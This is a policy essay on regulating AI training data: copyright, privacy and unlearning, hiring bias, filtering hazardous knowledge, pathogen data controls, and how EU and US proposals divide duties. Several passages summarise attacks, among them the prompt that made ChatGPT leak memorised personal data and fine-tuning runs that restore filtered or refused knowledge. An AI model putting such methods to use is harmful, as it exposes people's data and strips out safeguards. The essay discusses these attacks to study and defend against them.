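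A developer may also not know where its data came from. People build datasets out of other datasets and lose information about ownership in the process. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. A crawler can collect a pirated chapter from an ordinary web page, along with millions of other pages. If a developer trains on another model's outputs, the original sources may not appear in the developer's records.

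Tracing an answer back to its training data is harder. Researchers can estimate which training documents influenced an output most, but for a large model the estimates are rough and take a lot of computation. No one can reliably say that a particular paragraph owes 2% to one novel, so a law that paid authors according to their influence on each answer would rely on guesswork. Paying them according to what went into the dataset is more realistic, and it requires the kind of records that disclosure laws encourage companies to keep.

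### Personal data

Privacy advocates want rules on data because a trained model can reveal what it memorised. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It eventually began printing passages from its training data instead, some with people's contact details. They recovered more than 10,000 passages for about $200. OpenAI could block that trick, but no company can be sure it has blocked every other one. If the developer had removed the contact details before training, the model could not have revealed them.

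However, a model can be used to invade someone's privacy even if its training data contained nothing about them. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could often infer where Reddit users lived and how much they earned from comments that stated neither. Deleting training data would not prevent this, because the person using the model supplies the comments. Preventing it requires a rule about use, such as a ban on profiling tenants from their social media posts. Data rules are still worthwhile for addresses, medical records and other facts that a model could not infer.

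The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data even when it comes from a public website. A developer needs a legal basis for training on it, and most rely on "legitimate interest", which means weighing the company's purpose against people's rights. The developer must also tell people how it is using their data, and they can object or ask for the data to be corrected or erased, although each right has exceptions. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can justify training. But it said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that regulators could order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model.

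Regulators have generally asked for changes rather than erasure. Italy's authority forced ChatGPT offline in Italy in March 2023, and it returned about four weeks later with clearer notices and a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could opt out. An opt-out works for people who hear about it in time, but it is less useful to someone without an account who appears in a friend's post.

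### Removing one person from a model

A developer can delete a person's file from a dataset in seconds. Deleting its effect on a trained model is much harder. In a simplified form, each step of training changes the weights, θ, like this:

new θ = old θ − η × g(x, old θ)

Here x is the text the model is learning from, g is the direction of weight change that would increase the error on that text, and η sets the size of the step. Each change depends on the old weights, which reflect all the earlier text. If Maria's medical record was the fifth text out of a million, it slightly altered every later step. The developer can't undo this by subtracting the fifth change, because the later changes would also have been different without her record.

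The only general way to be certain is to train again without the record. For the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, that would mean repeating the ten-week training run to remove one person's record. A developer could plan for deletions by dividing its data into 100 parts and training a separate model on each. It would then have to retrain only the model trained on Maria's record, which would take about 1% of the computation. But 100 language models each trained on 1% of the data are usually much worse than one trained on all of it.

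Approximate methods, known as machine unlearning, train a model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted information. They take little computation but may hide the information without removing it. Zhang and colleagues tested several methods in 2024 and found that models kept about 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight less precisely, a common way to save memory.

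Even perfect removal would not always help. In 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. Presumably no document in the training data said so, and deleting everything true about the man would not have stopped the model from generating another false accusation.

For most people, the practical solution is for the developer to filter their information from its products immediately and leave it out of the next model it trains from scratch. Developers release new models often enough that the second step could take months rather than years. This approach won't work for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

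### Deleting the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes avoided having to remove individual records from a model by making a company delete the entire model. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition and misled some of them about it. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the models and algorithms built from those pictures. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to do something similar under a 2022 settlement, after its weight-loss app collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, agreed to delete its images and the models derived from them.

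These orders deter better than a small fine because the company loses what it gained by breaking the rules. They also spare a regulator from having to prove how much any one photograph mattered. But the companies that received these orders lost specialised tools. A general-purpose model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars and been trained on trillions of words, nearly all of which the developer may have obtained lawfully. Destroying it over a small part of the data would punish customers who did nothing wrong, so developers know that courts and regulators will probably be reluctant to order it.

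For a large model, a better penalty might be to make the company retrain without the data by a deadline, or give up the profits it made from using the data. Any order has to come before the company publishes the weights. It should also cover models trained on the original model's outputs, or the company could distil the model before deleting it.

### Does balanced data make hiring fair?

Supporters of regulating data to reduce bias say that application developers can't fix every problem that comes from the underlying model. During the negotiations over the AI Act, the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued, much as AI Now had, that biased training data would increase discriminatory outputs "irrespective of what product developers do".

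For high-risk systems, the Act requires training data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors. Suppliers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. These rules will help most when a system makes mistakes because its training data includes too few examples of some group. If a face recognition tool fails on dark-skinned women, training it on more photographs of them will probably improve it, because everyone agrees that a correct match is two pictures of the same person.

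Hiring data has no such right answer. Suppose a vendor trains a screening tool on 10,000 past applications from men and 10,000 from women, with 4,000 well-qualified people in each group. Managers interviewed half of the qualified men, 40% of the qualified women and nobody else. The dataset is balanced by sex, but a tool that accurately predicts the managers' choices will still select 2,000 men and 1,600 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. A million more applications of the same kind would only teach the tool the managers' bias more precisely. Removing names and sex might not help much, because the tool can often infer sex from colleges, clubs and career breaks.

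The vendor would have to change what the tool predicts. It could use ratings of job performance, but those exist only for people the managers hired, and supervisors can be biased too. Someone still has to decide what a fair result would be and then test whether the tool produces it.

The data-quality duty fits even less well when a vendor builds its tool on a general-purpose model, because the vendor may have no training data of its own. The Act applies only its rules on testing data to suppliers that don't train a model, and its data-quality duty doesn't apply directly to the developer of a general-purpose model. In the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues, the racial gap reversed in some later models, but the audit can't show whether the developers changed the original data or the later training. An employer needs to test the tool again after each update in either case.

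Testing for bias requires information that privacy law discourages companies from holding. An auditor can't compare results for Black and White applicants without knowing or estimating each applicant's race. The AI Act lets suppliers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when other data isn't enough, and they must protect the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. This is a sensible compromise, because a company that doesn't know its applicants' race can discriminate for years without finding out.

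## Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and fine-tuning can often expose it again. If the developer leaves that material out of the training data, there is much less to expose. Safety laws can therefore target training data, as copyright and privacy laws can.

A developer can filter its data voluntarily, and most frontier labs already do so in a basic way, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). A law could require filtering, or it could control access to the hazardous data itself so that few people could train a model on it. Filtering doesn't stop a developer that wants its model to have the dangerous ability. Access controls can, but only if the data isn't already public.

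Outsiders have found voluntary filtering hard to judge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that several frontier developers said they filtered their training data, but none gave precise details of what they had removed or how they had checked the result. The law does little to change this, because California's SB 53 leaves the choice of precautions to the developer and the EU's code of practice mentions filtering only as one example of a precaution.

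China comes closer to requiring developers to filter training data. Under a 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, developers are supposed to reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. That category includes political material, so a filtering requirement can also be used for censorship. A democratic legislature would need to define the forbidden material narrowly and make the definition hard to extend.

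### Filtering from the start: Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset and others on filtered versions.

The filter began with a list of terms taken from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. A program searched the training data and flagged every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest version of the filter removed all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small language model to review those from the last phase of training, and restored nearly half of them. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

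The researchers then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer separately. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, and the filtered models resisted throughout. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Some of those safeguards failed even when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models. This matters to regulators because businesses routinely fine-tune open models without meaning any harm.

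However, the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, which someone could probably rent for little more than $100, and a serious attacker would train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good material to train on. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 to create the test questions and the biology dataset used in the attack, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. If that is right, filtering protects most when the missing data is hard to get, which is a reason to combine filtering with access controls.

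The models were also weak. By the 6ND formula, training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations, roughly 4,000 times less than California's threshold. The tests measured factual knowledge, which is only part of being able to guide someone through a laboratory project. So the experiment is good evidence that filtering can keep specialised facts out of a small model, but it can't show how much a frontier model would infer without them.

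### Filtering late: Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot provided evidence from a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising during later training and traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The company removed both before publishing the weights, but kept ordinary coding tasks.

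Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint and had three attempts to take control of the program.

| Model | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same scores. Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without filtering, the new model scored 57 points higher than its predecessor, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. The difference may matter little to an attacker who can run the model repeatedly.

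This comparison does not fairly test filtering data from the start of training. Maier infers that K3.1 Pro uses the same base model as K3, so it would still have whatever K3 learned about hacking in its original training. The comparison also does not show how easily someone could restore the lost ability through fine-tuning.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated corporate networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three networks, and that neither completed the hardest one. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Less than six months after the June export order against Mythos, anyone could download a model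 with similar hacking ability, even though its developer had tried to reduce it.

Moonshot had said that it did not want an open release to push hacking ability beyond what closed models could already do, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It had never promised a harmless model, and AISI's result is consistent with what it said. Moonshot also argued that an open model helps defenders, for example by checking old code that nobody has reviewed for years. A regulator might reasonably want a stricter standard, since an ability can be unsafe to release openly even if another model already offers it.

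### What a model can look up or work out

A model trained without certain information can still use it when given it in a passage. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave models a passage containing the answer to each one. Models trained on filtered data did well. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics made them worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences held up against fine-tuning and supplied text together.

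O'Brien and colleagues point out that if dangerous material is easy to find online, a person could read it without AI. That is true of simple facts, and their questions were deliberately easy for a non-expert who had the passage. The point is less reassuring for a long technical paper that an amateur could download but not understand, because a capable model might explain it.

Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a developer that keeps its weights private can benefit from this weakness. It could train a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted researcher is using it.

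Useful and harmful knowledge also overlap, more in some fields than in others. A security engineer has to understand an attack to prevent it, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists hacking as a case where researchers still don't know how well filtering can work. In biology, vaccine researchers study the same viruses a weapon maker would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and warns that errors can remove good material.

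More capable models may also infer what the developer left out. An early hint of this came in 2019, when OpenAI removed non-English web pages from GPT-2's training data and found that the model could still translate some French, apparently because the filter had missed about ten megabytes of French text. A frontier model might similarly piece together dangerous knowledge from scattered remarks about a pathogen, or reason from ordinary textbooks to a conclusion that none of them states.

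This is probably a bigger problem for hacking than for biology. A model can practise hacking on a computer, get immediate feedback on whether the attack worked, and try again, so general coding skill and reinforcement learning can make up for much of the missing text. In biology, someone usually has to do an experiment to find out how a mutation changes a virus. The Kimi and Deep Ignorance results fit this explanation, although they differ in too many other ways to prove it.

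Filtering is even less reliable for shaping a model's tendencies. When earlier researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a precise fact comes from a few documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) likewise found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that screening training data does not guarantee a well-behaved model. A duty to filter could therefore reduce misuse but would do little to address the fear that a model might deceive the people in charge of it.

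### Controlling the hazardous data itself

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences rather than text. The developers of two of these, Evo 2 and ESM3, left out data on certain viruses, and both models then did poorly on tasks involving those viruses. Evo 2's weights are public, so other researchers fine-tuned it on sequences from viruses that infect humans. It became better at predicting such sequences and which variants of the Covid virus would escape immunity. Anyone with the data could therefore partly reverse the developers' filtering.

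In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) conclude that governments should control some pathogen data. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), with stricter access controls at each successive level.

| Level | Main contents | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genetic and protein data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs and download limits |
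| BDL-2 | Data on how animal viruses cross between species or avoid detection | Users must prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | Data on how human viruses spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that are worse than the known ones | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would send their programs to a secure computing facility instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to private companies as well as government-funded scientists. Scientists would get decisions by a deadline and could appeal. The government would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers would need it quickly.

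The controls would cover only newly created data. This makes sense because nobody can recall a sequence that thousands of laboratories have already copied, but it means the plan would not have prevented the fine-tuning of Evo 2. The plan rests on the assumptions that the most dangerous data doesn't exist yet and that AI needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already use genetic sequences alone to predict how well viruses will survive and spread. If future models can do this for the most dangerous traits, the higher levels of control will offer much less protection.

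The definitions also need work. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older US policies for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, because this is so subjective, but their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They expect the board to replace this wording with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it did, the proposal would be hard to enforce.

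More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on biological data, but no US law imposes anything like them. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* finds that the only federal biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties are those for a list of dangerous agents and toxins. A White House policy on high-risk biology, issued in July 2026, sets up a group to monitor AI in the field and does not bar funding for research that uses AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The administration also wants to train AI on massive scientific datasets to speed up discoveries, as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes, so it has reason to want data shared freely.

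Controls on access to dangerous data could reach developers that other regulatory triggers miss. The hypothetical firm with a $20 million budget, which escaped every compute and spending test, would still have needed the data. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) adds that a relatively small model can match a large one if its training data is specific enough.

But data is difficult to control. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024), in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*, explain that people can copy data easily, that using it doesn't use it up, and that AI can increasingly generate more of it. They suggest that data producers could plant hidden markers that reveal unauthorised training, and that data vendors could check who their customers are. These measures would work best on a small, expensive dataset with few legitimate users. They would do very little to keep hacking knowledge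 out of training data, because much of the relevant material is ordinary code.

### Could both camps support this?

Advocates focused on existential risk and those focused on near-term harms need some of the same tools. A regulator can't tell whether a developer removed dangerous biology or stolen medical records from its training data unless the developer documents its datasets and lets someone inspect them. Hausenloy and colleagues see present harms as a way to test these methods. Child sexual abuse material would be a good place to start. In 2023, David Thiel of Stanford University found such images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Almost nobody would object to a duty to screen them out, and regulators would learn how to check a filter before they had to judge disputed cases in biology.

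The two camps would disagree about how much developers should disclose. Near-term-harm advocates want developers to publish what is in their data, but a detailed list of hazardous documents would show attackers what to read. O'Brien and colleagues kept the documents they had removed private for a similar reason. Developers could show inspectors the full records and give the public a summary, though this would satisfy people who want oversight more than those who want openness.

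Filtering can also cause the harms that near-term-harm advocates oppose. Workers may have to read disturbing material to train the filter, and crude filters discriminate. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that a list of banned words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities from a widely used dataset. A law could require developers to protect these workers and test filters for discrimination, but existential-risk advocates would have to care enough to include those duties.

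Controls on pathogen data avoid most of these problems and might appeal even to people who oppose most AI regulation. They would place no duties on chatbot startups, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the controls would make it safer to publish models openly. The burden would fall mainly on biologists, who would have to classify their data before collecting it and wait for permission to use the most sensitive kinds.

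## Dividing duties between developers, deployers and governments

An AI law can divide duties among different kinds of companies. It could require developers to test for dangerous abilities, employers to check their hiring results, and software suppliers to fix security flaws. Some lawyers and economists think choosing a single target is a mistake because each duty should go to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

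The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Suppose sparks from a railway burn $100,000 of crops a year. The railway could fit guards to its engines for $20,000 a year, or the farmers could leave a strip beside the track unplanted, at a cost of $50,000. If the railway has to pay for burnt crops, it will fit the guards. If the guards and the empty strip each cost more than $100,000, it would be cheaper to let the crops burn and compensate the farmers.

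### Who could prevent the two harms most cheaply?

Dividing a duty can be cheaper, as the biased hiring tool shows. Suppose 1,000 employers use the same tool, and a bias test costs an employer $20,000. If every employer ran the test, the total would be $20 million. But if 900 of them use the tool's default settings, the vendor could test those settings thoroughly for, say, $200,000, and only the 100 employers that write their own instructions would need their own tests, for a total of $2.2 million. Every employer should still keep records of its decisions, because real applicants may differ from the vendor's test cases.

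The developer may not know that anyone uses its model for hiring, so its easiest useful step is to tell vendors what it knows about the model's biases and warn them before updating it.

The criminal could avoid the harm in the cyberattack by not attacking, but the law has to target someone who will respond to it. A developer that hosts its own model can refuse requests and suspend accounts fairly easily, though it will sometimes turn away honest security staff. The supplier of the vulnerable software can write a single fix for all the hospitals, and each hospital then only has to install it. A sensible law would put some duty on the developer, the supplier and the hospitals.

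### Where the principle fails

A regulator can't identify the least-cost avoider without knowing what each precaution costs and how well it works. Companies know more about this than regulators do, and they gain by exaggerating their own costs. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested an easier test, asking who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it and then act on the comparison. With AI, often nobody is well placed to do this, because the comparison requires both the developer's knowledge of the model and the employer's knowledge of the job.

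A second problem is that both companies may contribute to the same harm. Suppose a model's own bias gives women an impact ratio of 0.88, and an employer's instructions would produce the same ratio with an unbiased model. Either alone would pass the four-fifths rule. If the effects multiply, the ratio is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 0.77, which fails. If either company had to pay for all the harm, the other would have no reason to reduce its share. Courts can divide the blame only if someone can work out how much each company contributed.

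The principle also fails when the least-cost avoider cannot be made to pay for the harm. A foreign developer may have no staff or assets in the country, and a small one may have too little money to cover the damage. A firm worth $20 million that causes $1 billion of damage can lose only $20 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. This is a good argument for requiring precautions or insurance in advance instead of relying on liability alone.

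The cheapest way to prevent a harm can be unfair. For fake nude images, it might be for women to stop posting photographs of themselves, but hardly anyone thinks the law should require that. Advocates focused on near-term harms can reasonably insist that whoever profits from a risk should pay to reduce it, even when the victim could avoid it for less. Calabresi also accepted that a system for reducing accident costs has to be just.

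### How the EU AI Act gained a chapter on models

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to divide duties along the supply chain, but the European Commission's original proposal, published in April 2021, sorted AI by use and had no rules for general-purpose models. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among member states, proposed an article confirming that the Act would not cover a system merely because it was general-purpose. France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed this position. By December the member states had agreed to apply versions of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes.

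After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, foundation models became the most contentious part of the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament proposed separate duties for them in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. A compromise in December 2023 put basic documentation duties on general-purpose models and tougher duties on models with systemic risk. The final Act kept its rules on applications and put those on models in a separate chapter. The Commission's AI Office supervises the models, and national authorities supervise most of the applications.

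### Engler's proposal to hand over the model

While the member states were still negotiating, Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, argued in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022) that rules on general-purpose models would not make their applications safe. He wrote that a model has so many uses that good design cannot make it accurate and unbiased in all of them. Wang and Barocas later made a similar argument. Engler also objected that the rules would burden models that people use only for trivial tasks, such as recommending clothes.

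Engler wanted the duties to apply when a model moves into a high-risk use. A developer that wanted to sell its model for hiring, medicine, education or finance would have to give the customer the model itself, along with documentation of its data and training. The customer could then run as many tests as it liked, remove parts of the model or retrain it. Customers who reach a model only through the developer's servers can do much less, and they pay for each query, which discourages thorough testing. In return for the model, the customer would take on full responsibility from the developer.

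This would help solve the problem of missing information by giving the company that understands the use much of the technical access it lacks. It would also avoid having to define a general-purpose model, since the rule would cover any pre-trained model in a high-risk use. But a small vendor may not have the staff to examine a huge model or the computers to run it. If a hundred vendors used the same model, they would repeat much of the same work, and the developer would have little reason to fix the problems they found.

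The proposal suits the hiring tool much better than the cyberattack, because every extra copy of a frontier model is another that someone could steal. Engler conceded that the plan did not address what he called proliferation harms, such as deepfakes and harassment, and probably made them slightly worse. He thought no intervention at the model level could prevent them. That was too pessimistic, since developers can filter their training data and suspend abusive accounts.

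### What developers must tell the companies downstream

The final AI Act requires developers to pass on information but lets them keep the model. It calls them "providers", a word it also uses for vendors that sell AI systems under their own names. The provider of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. An annex sets the minimum contents:

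- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- its acceptable-use policy and licence
- its architecture, number of parameters, and input and output formats
- the technical means needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the developer selected and cleaned it

A vendor building a hiring tool would learn a lot about how to connect the model to its software, but not necessarily whether the model favours applicants with certain names. The documentation that regulators can demand must cover the developer's methods for detecting bias, where applicable, but the list for vendors omits them. A vendor could argue that a known racial gap is a "limitation" it needs to understand. The annex would be better if it required developers to share relevant test results and warn customers about updates that change them.

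Information also has to travel in the other direction. An employer that discovers a serious incident must tell the vendor, and the vendor must tell the authorities. The Act does not clearly require the vendor to tell the model's developer, which may be the only company able to fix the problem for everyone else.

The Act only partly closed the loophole that AI Now had warned about, in which a developer escapes responsibility by forbidding high-risk uses in its instructions. If a company turns a general chatbot into a hiring tool, the company takes on the duties of a high-risk provider. The chatbot's original provider must cooperate and share information, unless it clearly specified that the chatbot was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Even then, the separate duties on the provider of the underlying model still apply.

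### When fine-tuning makes a company the provider

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the company's duties as a provider cover only its own changes. For example, it must document only the data it added.

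The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25. By the 6ND formula, a company would have to fine-tune the model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it. A vendor adapting the model to read CVs would use far fewer. It would still have duties as the provider of a hiring system, which matter most for discrimination.

The rule works badly for dangerous modifications, because they can take very little compute. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, an attempt to restore a model's missing biology knowledge took only about 0.05% of the compute used to train it. Someone who removed a model's refusals and published the result would almost certainly fall below the one-third threshold, while a company that trained the model extensively in Finnish might exceed it. A better rule would also cover anyone who knowingly removes safeguards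 against serious harm and distributes the modified model, however little compute that took.

### Open-weight models

Open weights can make the hiring tool safer. The vendor has the access that Engler wanted, and can keep using the version it tested, so a developer's update can't change whom the tool selects. In the cyberattack, open weights are a disadvantage because the attacker has the same access. A law that treats all open-weight models alike will probably be too strict for one case or too lenient for the other.

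The AI Act treats open-weight models differently depending on whether they pose systemic risk. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic information about its architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the documentation for regulators and vendors. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whose developers must assess and reduce that risk however they release the weights. This roughly follows the least-cost principle, because the developer is the only company that can delay publication or change what everyone will download.

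After a model is published, other companies have to take over the duties. Cloud providers can refuse to host a model that a regulator has found dangerous, and platforms can remove versions advertised as having no safeguards. These measures will stop casual users more often than determined attackers, who can keep a copy on their own machines. Hospitals and their software suppliers will therefore have to defend against those attackers.

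Foreign developers of systemic-risk models must appoint a representative in the EU, but a company with no European business might ignore the rule. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its market and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat the European company as the model's provider. That gives regulators someone to hold responsible. But the company might then have to summarise training data it has never seen, which may discourage it from using the model.

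### Federal and state power in the United States

The choice of target also affects which level of government has power. Under several US proposals, the federal government would oversee frontier models and the states would keep most of their authority over uses of AI. The dispute is mainly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

There are practical reasons for this division. Testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon may require secret information, and it would be wasteful for all fifty states to run their own tests. States are better placed to deal with local employers and landlords, whom they already regulate.

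| Proposal | Who would oversee models | Who would oversee uses | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 executive order | No new federal regulator; federal lawsuits against state laws | States, though their laws face the same lawsuits | In effect, but cannot repeal state laws |
| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Federal government, without a new AI regulator | Existing federal agencies, and states through general laws | Not enacted |
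| FRONTIER Act | Department of Commerce | States and existing federal agencies | Introduced in July; not law |
| Cantwell's framework | Federal standards body, with government and independent testers | Federal principles for important decisions; division with states unsettled | No bill text |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Federal regulator; states could set stricter rules | Mostly states | Policy proposal |

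President Trump's executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to sue over state AI laws it considered unlawful, and told other agencies to look for ways to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome AI laws. The order's named example, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, regulates uses of AI. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, objected in the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025) that the order punished states for protecting residents from frauds and deepfakes. An executive order can't override a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency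 Can Erase State AI* (2026).

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. States would keep general laws, such as those on fraud and child protection, and existing federal agencies would handle AI in their own fields. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, which is sympathetic to the plan, notes that a national framework needn't override every state AI law. But a ban on regulating development would affect far more than rules on catastrophic risk, and could threaten measures that near-term-harm advocates also want, including California's requirement that developers document their training data.

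### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the most detailed of these proposals. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

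The bill they introduced in July, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), went some way towards both. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year if, over three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department would also judge whether their precautions were adequate. Precautions would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. It is hard to see how an assessor could reliably weigh possible medical advances against a small chance of mass death.

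The bill improves on the state laws by counting the theft of model weights as a critical incident even if nobody has been hurt. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or in-house use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would last at most 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. Later orders would last up to 90 days and be renewable, and a court could review them. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill, an order like the one against Anthropic in June would have needed written reasons and a deadline, unless the government gave a different justification.

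An emergency order would normally apply to fine-tuned versions of a model too, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. Someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the weights could apparently keep using them. The bill deals with open weights more effectively before release, because releasing weights is one of the changes that can require a new risk assessment.

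States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. They could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reports. It is unclear whether "new" means that California's existing SB 53 would survive, or whether it refers to any duty that federal law doesn't already impose. Obligations about bias fall outside these three subjects, so Colorado could probably still require the vendor of a hiring tool to document it.

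The bill would bar states from introducing incident-reporting rules for developers of any AI model, including models too small to trigger the federal duties. If a company trained an unusually good hacking model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the bill would not treat the company as a frontier developer, and no state could introduce a rule requiring it to report an accident. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so it could not close this gap as training became more efficient.

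The timing also leaves a gap, because the bar on state rules has no delayed start date, while developers would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a similar imbalance in OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law, which specified preemption in far more detail than methods for measuring risk.

### Cantwell's framework and ARI's blueprint

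Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on October 7, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write mandatory safety standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. Open-source models would have specialised standards. The framework also extends beyond frontier models by calling for human oversight of consequential AI decisions. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that the framework has no legislative text and could become more than one bill. Cantwell has said she wants a federal standard, but the effect on state laws will depend on the wording of those bills.

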